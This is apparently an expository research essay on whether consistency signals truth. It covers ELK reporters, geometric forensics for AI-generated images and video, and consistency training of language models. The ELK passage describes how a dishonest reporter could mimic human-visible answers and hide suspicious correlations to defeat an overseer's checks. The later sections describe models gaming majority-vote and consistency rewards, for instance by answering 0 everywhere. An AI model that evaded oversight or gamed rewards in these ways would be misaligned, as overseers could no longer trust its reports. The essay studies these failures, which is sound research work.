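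Comparing answers across different situations is a better test. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, which is obvious in the video of one but invisible in the video of the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first case may be describing only what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example, in which a thief will take the diamond unless the AI stops him. Under a typical plan, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. An innocent-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people don't know that. After this action, the predictor expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. A human simulator explains this as a person would, so it gives tampering and real safety about a 25% chance each. Since either one explains the video, it gives both together only a 0.5% chance,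 although two unrelated events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49%, real safety 1% and both together 0.5%, which is about what unrelated events should give. An overseer could penalise the human simulator's suspiciously low figure for both together without knowing what the action does.

A reporter trained against this penalty might become honest, or it might learn to hide the pattern. Christiano and colleagues sketch how the reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and remove any correlations that people would find suspicious. They suspect that some such strategy always exists. If it didn't, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually need further assumptions, such as a preference for simplicity, to choose between consistent stories.

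The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposed defence, which is to reward reporters for giving more varied answers. A human simulator's answers would vary less, because it gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or secretly gone. But a reporter could earn this reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. Each answer would be consistent with what people can see, and most could still be false.

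### Is it harder to lie consistently?

There is a good argument that true accounts are easier to keep consistent than false ones. A witness who describes a real evening at the cinema doesn't need to plan her answers or check them against each other. The events all happened, so they are consistent with each other and with the ticket sales, the weather and what other people saw. If she invented the evening, she would have to choose a film, a seat and a route home, and each new detail could conflict with an earlier one or with evidence she doesn't know about. Ten details form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred form 4,950.

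Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this argument for AI. If training compares a reporter's answers across randomly chosen situations, a dishonest reporter may have to account for exponentially many situations, while an honest one can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Answering honestly might then be the way to pass that takes the least computation, and training that favours less computation would tend to produce an honest reporter.

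The argument is strongest when someone has to make up each falsehood separately, can't predict the next question, and doesn't know which facts the questioner can check. A forger who pastes a person into a photograph is in this position, because the person's shadow has to match lighting that the forger didn't choose. A language model that invents a date whenever someone asks for one is in the same position if it answers each question without seeing its earlier answers.

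Consistency is much weaker evidence of truth when all the falsehoods come from one source. Someone who builds an imaginary room in graphics software gets consistent shadows without extra work, because the program calculates them all from the same lamp. The parity of bits 1 and 2 is no harder to compute than the parity of bits 1 and 3. A model that has learned a mistaken theory, or that answers as a believer in astrology would, can also apply the same beliefs to each new question without keeping track of its earlier answers. Even a separate falsehood can be easy to make consistent if the check ignores the direction of the change, as when a shadow is moved along its ray.

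Reporting the truth can also take a lot of computation. If a predictor represents the vault as a huge number of atoms, a direct translator has to work out which atoms make up the diamond, and this may get harder as the predictor grows. The human simulator only needs a model of how people think, which stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor a trillion times larger than that human model. A dishonest reporter could use a model only twice as large as the human one to find the correlations it needs to hide, with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires. They say this argument is far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may still give honest reporters a large advantage.

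Known cases can expose a false picture however easy it is to maintain, but it may take many of them. Ten were enough for parity because two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. If a human simulator is wrong in only 2% of situations, ten random known cases will miss it 82% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 150. The overseer would need a source other than the camera to learn what really happened in each case, because the human simulator is wrong only when the video is misleading.

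## Whether image and video generators have learned the geometry

An image generator that had fully learned the geometry of scenes would produce consistent shadows as easily as graphics software does. Its pictures of events that never happened would pass every check on shadows, reflections and vanishing points, so passing them would be weak evidence that a picture is authentic.

Generators could come to produce geometrically consistent pictures in several ways. Larger models trained on more pictures might learn geometry as a by-product, developers might train a model on a geometric rule, or someone might repair a picture after the model has produced it. Learning from scale should improve results on all the checks together, but training on one rule or repairing one kind of error may improve results only on the constraint it targets.

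### DALL·E 2 in 2022

Farid asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for 25 photos of a kitchen with a tiled floor. In each kitchen, the lines between the tiles met at their vanishing points to within a few pixels, but the countertop's perspective did not match the floor's. The countertop's vanishing point was not on the floor's horizon, which no arrangement of the furniture could explain.

He also asked for pictures of three cubes on a sidewalk. The cubes correctly had no shadows on a cloudy day and crisp ones on a sunny day, and most of the sunny shadows looked plausible. But when he drew lines from the shadows to the objects in 25 sunny pictures, he found none in which a single light could have cast all the shadows.

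DALL·E 2 did worse with mirrors. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. Farid drew the lines on two of the more convincing pictures, and those failed too. He suggested that the model had trained on fewer pictures of mirrors than of floors and shadows.

The model usually got perspective right within one surface and shadows roughly right for one object, but did not make them consistent across the picture. Farid thought scale might fix this, because Google's Parti generator had become much more realistic as it grew from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. He also suggested that developers could deliberately leave in small perspective errors, which people wouldn't notice but analysts could use to identify generated pictures.

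### Classifiers that see only geometry

Drawing lines by hand is too slow for a large collection of pictures. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the search for geometric differences between real and generated pictures. They captioned real photographs with a captioning model and gave the captions to image generators, mainly Kandinsky 3. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and kept only the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. This left 13,840 of the 315,000 generated indoor pictures.

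Three more classifiers then tried to separate the hard pictures from real photographs without seeing any pixels. One received only the straight line segments in each picture. Another received the outlines of objects and their shadows, and a third received a perspective field, which is an estimate of how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

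| Scenes | Pixel classifier | Best geometric classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.51 | 0.82 (line segments) |
| Outdoor | 0.51 | 0.84 (perspective fields) |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.80 (perspective fields or shadows) |

The geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across the test sets. Though trained on Kandinsky pictures, they also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α, but not on DeepFloyd pictures. The shadow classifier sometimes caught what the perspective classifier missed. For example, in one picture with believable perspective, two chairs had shadows from different lights.

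These results show that generated pictures differ from photographs in their geometry, but not that the geometry is impossible. A generator might tend to show rooms straight on, with long unbroken edges and few overlapping objects. A classifier could learn to recognise that style from the line segments, even if every line met at the correct vanishing point. Using captions from real photographs controls for the subject of a picture but not for its composition. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines, shadows and perspective fields could distinguish generated pictures from photographs better than chance, although the trained classifiers did better.

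They also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced the classifiers, and in the examples they print, these regions often contain visible errors. This suggests the classifiers respond at least partly to real violations. But a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 ranks a real photograph as more suspicious than a generated picture in 16% of pairs. Shadow lines that clearly fail to meet in a scene with one light are stronger evidence, because anyone who doubts them can redraw them.

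Sarkar and colleagues doubted that more data would solve the problem. Correct perspective and shadows require a generator to coordinate fine details across the whole picture, and they guessed that this would take a new kind of model.

### Sixteen generators and a grey sphere

A more recent study, *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 image generators released over four years. It used photographs of about 1,000 indoor rooms, each lit by a flash from up to 24 directions. Every photograph contains a real grey sphere, whose shading shows where the light comes from. The researchers covered the sphere with a flat grey disc, asked a generator to paint a matte grey sphere there, and measured how many degrees the light direction implied by the painted sphere differed from that of the real one. This is an external check, because the correct answer comes from the original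 photograph.

These are the median errors for eight of the models:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 12 billion | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6 billion | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 billion | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | 16.7° |
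| HiDream | July 2025 | 17 billion | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17 billion | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8 billion | 34.8° |

If a lamp is three metres away, an error of 11.4 degrees is like moving it about 60 centimetres to one side, and one of 34.8 degrees is like moving it about two metres.

Neither newer nor larger models did better. The most accurate model came out in November 2024, and its successors in the FLUX.2 family were less accurate. Within that family, an eightfold increase in parameters reduced the error by less than one degree. Google's Nano Banana models were the most accurate closed models but slightly less accurate than the two best open ones. Scale has therefore not improved light direction in the way Farid thought it might improve perspective.

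The models did best when the light came from the front or from above, with median errors of about 12 degrees. The error was 20 to 23 degrees for light from the left or right, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind the sphere. These figures leave out the three worst models. The models tended to make the light more frontal than it was, possibly because most photographs have frontal light.

The models were better at reproducing how light changes across a room. A nearby lamp lights two objects from different directions, so the researchers had each model paint two spheres and measured the angle between their light directions. For 12 of the 16 models, the median difference from the true angle was 5 degrees or less. A model that only matched each sphere to its immediate surroundings, or applied one typical light to the whole picture, would be unlikely to do this well. But the differences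 can be positive or negative, so a median near zero shows only that a model has no overall tendency to exaggerate or flatten the variation. Its errors in individual pictures can still be large. The angle can also be right when both spheres are lit from the wrong side.

On real spheres, the fitting procedure missed the reference direction by a median of 9.35 degrees, which Giroux and colleagues treat as an upper limit on its measurement error. The best two models' errors are close to that limit, so their true errors may be much smaller than the table suggests, and the test might not detect further improvement. The reported errors also include only usable spheres. The study counted about 97% of Z-Image Turbo's attempts as usable, but only 16% of Hunyuan 2.1's.

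The test used only indoor scenes with one dominant light and none directly behind the sphere. The generator also started from a real photograph, so the test measures how well it matches existing light. A generator that invents a whole scene has to make all of it consistent. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026, and later ones may do better.

Viewers would miss most of these errors, since earlier experiments cited by Giroux and colleagues found that people start to notice wrong lighting when it is off by about 30 to 40 degrees. A forensic analyst would have difficulty too. In the simulation by Kee and colleagues, the shadow check needed about 50 constraints to catch most fakes when the two lights were 10 degrees apart. They measured that angle in the picture, not in the room, so the comparison is rough, but exposing an object added by FLUX.1 Fill could take dozens of carefully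 marked shadows.

### Drawing a missing shadow

Morita and colleagues removed the object's shadow from each ShadowBench scene and asked image editors to add one, without saying where it should fall. A vision-language model then reported whether the new shadow pointed left, right or down. The reported direction was correct for 79.7% of the pictures from FLUX.1 Kontext, 79.0% from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, 73.4% from OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and 61.0% from OmniGen2. Guessing would give 33.3%. Some of the errors came from the vision-language model misreading the shadows, since three people who judged FLUX.1 Kontext's pictures put its score at 85.9%.

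Open vision-language models that had to name the missing direction in words averaged only 35.6%, so models seem to learn more about light from producing pictures than from describing them. But the three categories are so broad that a shadow can be tens of degrees off and still count as pointing left, even though a forensic check could reject it.

### Repairing vanishing points

A separate tool can correct a generator's geometric errors after the picture is finished. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) does this for buildings. The user taps the intended vanishing point, then marks where a building's edge should run and where it runs now. The tool erases the strip between the two lines, and a modified version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 repaints it. The researchers trained this model on about 50,000 street scenes with known vanishing points. In addition to the usual training objective,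 they penalised the model when its picture and the real one differed in how many strong edges pointed at each vanishing point.

They tested it on 250 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50 each from FLUX.1 and PixArt-α, mostly of buildings along straight roads. The table shows the share of vanishing points that were too far from the intended direction:

| Source of the pictures | More than 3° off, before | More than 3° off, after | More than 5° off, before | More than 5° off, after |
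|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 39.0% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| FLUX.1 | 30.0% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| PixArt-α | 24.0% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 5.8% |

The repair removed about a quarter to a half of the errors above 3 degrees, but it did not reduce the larger errors in the FLUX.1 pictures. Part of the gain came from the new training penalty. In the Stable Diffusion pictures, 26.9% of the vanishing points were still more than 3 degrees off after repair with the penalty, compared with 32.2% without it.

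The scoring is also generous. A detector looks for vanishing points in the repaired picture, and if it finds several, only the one closest to the target counts. A picture of a street could therefore get a perfect score even if some of the street's parallel edges still met elsewhere.

ControlVP changes only the outlines of buildings. Okumura and colleagues note that it can't correct road markings, so the buildings in a repaired street may be consistent with each other but not with the lanes between them, much like DALL·E 2's countertops and floors. A careful user can avoid this by using the markings as the reference for the buildings. The researchers did not test shadows or reflections, and repainting a wall should not be expected to improve either. Both remain held-out checks, which are checks the tool was not built to satisfy. The user also supplies the correct geometry, so a repaired picture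 that passes a vanishing-point check is little evidence of what the generator has learned.

### Shadows from estimated light

Other researchers supply the generator with information about light. *VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) generates shadows for objects that have been pasted into photographs. It first predicts roughly where the shadow belongs. It then estimates the direction of the light and the depth of the scene from the picture, and uses both to guide a diffusion model that paints the shadow.

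They compared the results with the real shadows in 750 test photographs and measured the error rate inside the true shadow region, in effect the share of the shadow that the system missed. Where the background contained other objects with shadows, this rate was 36.0%, compared with 42.3% for the best earlier method. Where the background had no such shadows to copy, the improvement was much smaller, from 38.4% to 37.3%. In both cases, errors in colour and brightness over the whole picture were larger than with the earlier method.

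Even with estimates of both light and depth, the system missed 36.0% of the true shadow. It missed 36.9% without the depth estimate and 39.0% without the light estimate, so explicit information about light helps.

The score measures how much a generated shadow overlaps one real shadow, not whether the shadow lines meet at one light. A shadow that points the right way but is too short loses overlap, while one with its tip in the wrong place can still score well if it covers most of the true region. Li and Zhang show examples with better shadow directions, but we can't tell from the overlap scores how many of the new shadows would pass a forensic test.

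### Training video models on geometry

Video allows a further check, because two frames show the same scene from different positions. Suppose a camera with focal length 1 moves one unit to the right without turning. A fixed point (X, Y, Z) appears at (X/Z, Y/Z) before the move and at ((X − 1)/Z, Y/Z) after it. Its height in the picture does not change, however far away it is. A window corner at (0.2, 0.3) in the first frame must therefore be somewhere on the horizontal line y = 0.3 in the second. Other camera movements give lines at other angles, called epipolar lines. A single 3 × 3 matrix F describes them all, and matching points x and x′, written in the form (x, y, 1), must satisfy

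x′ᵀFx = 0

Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, measure violations with the Sampson error, which approximates the squared distance between the points and their epipolar lines:

S = (x′ᵀFx)² / (‖∇ₓ(x′ᵀFx)‖² + ‖∇ₓ′(x′ᵀFx)‖²)

In the example, x′ᵀFx is the difference in height and the denominator is 2. If the window corner belongs at (0.1, 0.3) but appears at (0.1, 0.35), the error is 0.05²/2, or 0.00125. If it appears at (−0.1, 0.3) instead, the error is zero, because a point a third as far away would appear there. Like the shadow check, this check misses errors along the line.

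Nobody knows the camera's movement in a generated video, so the researchers estimated F from matching points in the video. They had Wan 2.1, an open video model, generate several videos for each prompt, ranked them by average epipolar error, and trained the model to prefer the more consistent ones. The error fell by 31%, and people's ratings of the videos' consistency rose from 54% to 72%. Training did not use these ratings, so their rise is some evidence that the videos improved in ways people can see. The rule holds only for things that don't move, so the training videos showed still scenes filmed by a moving camera. The researchers report that the benefit carried over to scenes with motion.

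A video that repeats one still image satisfies the epipolar rule perfectly, so a generator can raise its score without learning any geometry, an example of Goodhart's law. Kupyn and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards change over time. Other groups have faced the same problem. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) rewards a model when tracking each point forwards and then backwards through a video returns it to its starting place. According to the paper, nearly static videos would score well without being any more coherent, so the training also keeps new videos close to those the model produced beforehand. *WorldAlign* (2026) penalises videos in which the camera moves too little.

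Several other 2026 methods use a neural network to check the geometry. *VideoGPA* (2026) has a network estimate the depth and camera position in each frame, rebuilds the frames from those estimates, and scores videos higher when they match their reconstruction. *VIGOR* (2026) compares individual points between frames and can use the resulting score to choose among candidates during generation, without retraining the model. *VGGRPO* (2026) averages the error over the three worst views, so that a few bad frames still affect the score when most are good. *GeoFlow* (2026) extends the idea to moving objects by also checking that their appearance stays consistent.

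These rewards are less strict checks than the epipolar rule. The judging network can make mistakes, and a generator may learn to exploit them. Kupyn and colleagues found that the epipolar rule gave more reliable preferences than scores from such networks. *VGGRPO* also rewards smooth camera movement, so an authentic video shot with a shaky hand would lose points.

Making frames more consistent with each other does not necessarily make the lighting more accurate. If a shadow points the wrong way but stays fixed to the floor as the camera moves past, every point on it satisfies the epipolar rule. So does a mirror whose reflection stays fixed like a painting. The reward can correct a wall that bends or a table that changes shape, but it does not directly train the model to light a scene from a single sun position.

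### Mirrors and falling objects

Mirrors still seem difficult for generators. *Fill My Mirror* (September 2026) reported that generators often painted plausible reflections with the wrong orientation, distorted shapes or misplaced objects. Its own method constrains the reflection with the geometry of the scene. *MirrorWorld* (2026) adapts a video model to mirrors, and shows reflections that follow the moving camera in bathrooms, bedrooms and cluttered rooms. Viewers can judge from such examples whether a reflection looks right, but they would find small errors only by matching points on the objects with their reflections and drawing lines between them. Researchers are still building special systems for mirrors, which also suggests that scale alone has not solved the problem.

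Video allows checks that a single picture can't, because objects can fall too slowly even when every frame has perfect perspective. A dropped object falls ½gt² in time t, so a ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land if air resistance is negligible. An overseer can test this ratio without knowing the size of the scene or the playback speed. Giroux and colleagues cite a 2026 study of gravity in generated videos by Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues. According to its title, the models "suffer sub-Earth gravity".

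### Does AI model the physics of the world?

In a 2025 TED talk, Farid said he still uses geometry to identify generated pictures because AI "fundamentally doesn't model the physics and geometry of the world" and so tends to violate them. His example, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’*, is a generated picture of four captured soldiers on the floor of a cell. It has no coherent vanishing point, its shadows are inconsistent, and its noise pattern does not match a camera's.

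The statement is right for ordinary image generators if he meant that they don't start from an explicit scene with a camera and a lamp, as graphics software does. It is too strong if he meant that they represent nothing about geometry. Sarkar and colleagues cite several studies that recovered depth and surface orientation from inside image generators. The best models put the light within about 12 degrees of its true direction, and most reproduce how it changes across a room. A system that had learned only local textures would be unlikely to do either.

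The second half of his statement, that AI tends to violate the geometry, fits the evidence better. A model can learn roughly where light comes from and still fail a check that requires every shadow line to meet at one point. How often current models fail is less clear. Farid's 2022 tests covered one generator with 25 pictures of each kind, and the later studies measured other things, such as a classifier's accuracy or the shading on a sphere. None of them repeated his tests of kitchens, cubes and mirrors on a 2026 generator. Doing so would show directly whether scale has helped generators pass the checks that forensic analysts use.

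## What happens when language models are trained to be consistent

A language model can become more consistent because it has learned more about the world, or because it has learned how the questions are related and adjusts its answers to match. Researchers can tell which has happened by testing the model on rules that nobody optimized it to obey, and on questions whose outcomes are known.

### Prompting for consistency

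The researchers who tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions in 2023 also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt, as a simple stand-in for training. In one version, the model had to write out the opposite of the question first and then answer both together. Whichever of the two questions someone asks, the model then considers the same pair, so its answers should fit. The table shows the share of strong violations:

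| Rule | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, new prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.9% | 2.9% | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| Paraphrase | 12.5% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 51.0% |

Both models improved on negation and got worse on paraphrases. On Bayes' rule, GPT-4 got worse and GPT-3.5-turbo improved. The improvement on negation didn't spread to the other rules, but the samples are too small to prove that fixing one rule harms another. For example, GPT-4's failures on paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 among 104 questions.

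Another prompt had the models restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. Strong paraphrase violations rose to 14.4% for GPT-4 and 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, although this step should have reduced them. The models didn't always restate paraphrases in the same form, and the extra instructions may have confused them.

### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues used their arbitrage metric to correct forecasts as well as to score them. When a trader bets against inconsistent forecasts, the prices that guarantee the largest profit are themselves consistent, so they can replace the original forecasts. The researchers built a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which handles each question in four steps:

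1. It writes the related questions that a rule requires, such as the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model, GPT-4o-mini, for a forecast on each question.
3. It calculates the prices to which a trader would move these forecasts.
4. It returns the new price for the original question.

In the earlier example, with forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 45%.

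ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be inconsistent, because it handles each question separately. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts to answer the original question, giving about 55%, and the last two to answer the first paraphrase, giving about 65%. The answers are still about 10 points apart. The researchers therefore also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. With the negation rule, each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds require 16.

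The method made forecasts more consistent on the rule it used, and more rounds helped further. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for ExpEvidence. A version that used both negation and paraphrase improved on both. But the method did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules it hadn't used. These were preliminary experiments with one small model, and they left out Cond and CondCond, two of the rules that had tracked accuracy best.

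### Why removing a contradiction helps so little

Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones always lowers their total squared error across all the related questions, as described earlier. But the one forecast that someone needs may still get worse.

In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared distance from the true chances still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first gets worse.

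To do better, a forecaster must know which of the conflicting forecasts is more likely to be wrong. That can't be determined from the numbers alone, so the researchers looked at the reasons behind each forecast.

### Reconciling forecasts with their reasons

The researchers took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. They grouped each question with its opposite and with questions about a chain of events in which each event implies the next. Some groups also included a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The average group contained about seven questions. GPT-5.1 first answered each question separately, searching the news and giving a probability and its reasons.

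They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts. It reads a whole group of questions with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasons, and gives a new probability for one question at a time. Training minimized the sum of three terms with nearly equal weights: the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known, a penalty for violating the three kinds of rule, and a penalty for moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The 1,587 test questions all appeared after the smaller model's release, so it could not have learned their outcomes in training.

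The trained model's Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and its violation scores fell by between 82% and 90%, depending on the rule. Some of these scores are squared, which makes the improvement look larger. For an event and its opposite, the typical gap between the sum of the forecasts and 100% fell from about 22 percentage points to 7.

The researchers compared this with several alternatives. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. Sum violations occur when probabilities that should add up to one don't. Order violations occur when an event gets a higher probability than another event it guarantees.

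| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained on ten forecasts of the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
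| Trained without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with a list of the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Applying the rules alone, by moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values, removes every measured violation by construction but improves the Brier score by only 2.8%.

Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile each group tests whether a capable model can do better without training. The model received the questions, its first forecasts and a list of the rules, but not its earlier reasons. The prompt included an instruction not to make arbitrary changes just to force consistency. The revised forecasts satisfied every rule, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse. When GPT-5.1 instead received its earlier reasons and revised one question at a time, the score improved by 5.8%, but most of the violations remained.

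When trained without the reasons, the smaller model could still learn to spot conflicts and make statistical corrections, but its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from the nearest consistent forecasts.

Accuracy improved by 9.7% without the consistency penalty and by 9.3% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The penalty removed many more violations but did not make the forecasts measurably more accurate. The model also did about as well when it saw ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions. Simply averaging ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method.

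These results support using the penalty to make forecasts consistent, since it removed most of the violations that remained after training on outcomes and did not measurably reduce accuracy. But the researchers measured only the kinds of violation that the penalty covered, so we don't know whether the revised forecasts would also do better on a held-out check, such as one on conditional probabilities.

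### Training on outcomes alone

Researchers can also train a model for accuracy and then check whether its consistency improves. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to write about 52,000 training questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency.

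They tested the result, OpenForecaster, on the consistency questions about events up to 2028 from Paleka and colleagues. These are the average guaranteed profits for each rule:

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
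| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All rules together | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Violations fell by 15% overall under this metric, but by only 4% under the frequentist metric. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match these detailed results.

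The model became more consistent on nine of the ten rules without being trained on any of them, which suggests that learning to forecast makes a model somewhat more consistent. But the gains didn't match the earlier correlations. Consistency on Cond had tracked accuracy best across forecasters, yet it improved by only 15% here, and by 2% under the frequentist metric. Consistency on Negation got worse, even though that looks like the easiest rule to follow. One possible reason is that nearly all the training questions asked for a short answer in words, such as a name, so the model had little practice with yes-or-no events.

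### Rewarding answers that agree

The most direct way to train for consistency is to reward a model for giving the same answer repeatedly. In majority-vote training, the model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one is rewarded. This method needs no answer key, so developers can use it on problems nobody has solved.

The reward depends only on which answer is most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, so training makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, continued training drives the probability of the answer the model initially favours towards 100%. As the model's answers converge, its accuracy on this problem falls from 35% towards zero. If the right answer had started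 at 45% instead, accuracy would have risen towards 100%.

Training on majority votes can help at first, when the model's most common answers are mostly right. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that accuracy can collapse later as the model learns to exploit the votes. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that more agreement did not make answers more accurate.

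*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. In a problem about making a sugar solution of a certain strength, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. But it gave 0 as its final answer to both. Both answers earned the full reward because all of the model's attempts at each problem ended in 0.

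The theorem doesn't explain this example, since 0 was presumably not the model's most probable answer to either problem at the start. The theorem treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so it can learn a single behaviour that produces agreement on every problem.

Varying the questions can make this kind of training more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy declined sharply with ordinary majority voting in every setting it tested, while a method that also used rephrased problems remained stable. But a model that always answers 0 would also answer 0 to a rephrased problem, so rephrasing alone can't rule out that habit.

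### Training against a trader

Rewarding coherent probabilities is stricter than rewarding repeated answers, because different questions can require different probabilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalizing a model by the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. The justification is Bruno de Finetti's theorem that guaranteed profit is impossible exactly when a single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. If the penalty is zero, the forecasts also pass every other test based on the laws of probability.

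Andrews suggests similar penalties for choices, for instance when a model's choices from different budgets contradict each other, so that no set of preferences can explain them. Such a penalty may have little to correct in simple cases, because GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on an earlier test of consistency in choices between two goods. Andrews reports no training experiments and stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs or goals.

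Dragonevskiy trained models with a penalty on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In the first experiment, control runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on facts with known answers, while other runs added the penalty. The trader could bet on an event and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. The typical guaranteed profit on negations was 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 with the penalty.

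But two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed. When told that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, for example, the collapsed models did no better than chance at comparing A with C. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 50%. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with whether the statements were true.

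In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added an anchor, a Brier-score penalty on statements whose truth is known. Eight of ten runs then stayed accurate enough to meet a preset standard, and another narrowly missed it. Average accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% in the control runs. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the trader's penalty and kept the best version from each run, so the anchor wasn't the only change. However, four runs with the anchor and the original weight did equally well on facts.

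In a further comparison, using the anchor without the penalty on the trader's profit reduced violations of the negation rule but did not make answers agree more across question formats. The penalty was what improved agreement across formats, while the anchor kept the model tied to the facts.

These experiments also give better evidence than ArbitrageForecaster that training on some consistency checks can improve consistency on a held-out one. The trader never bet on transitive relations, such as the one between A, B and C, yet the average guaranteed profit on them fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015 with the anchor and the penalty. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. But in the first experiment, consistency did not improve over the original model on the chance that two statements are both true, and the held-out tests used much the same vocabulary as the training statements.

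The balance may be hard to maintain in larger models. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same settings collapsed despite the anchor. Four more runs with different weights stayed accurate, but Dragonevskiy treats those as exploratory.

### Goodhart's law and the cheapest way to pass

Under Goodhart's law, a consistency score tends to stop tracking accuracy once models are trained to increase it. Training changes a model in whatever way raises the score, and there are often easier ways to do that than learning more about the world. These experiments show several of them.

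A model can give consistent answers by working out one and deriving the others from it. The prompt that made GPT-4 consider a question and its opposite together encouraged this. A model can make even a bad forecast consistent with the forecast for the opposite outcome by subtracting the first probability from 100%. It can also give the same answer every time, such as 50% for every forecast or 0 for every science problem.

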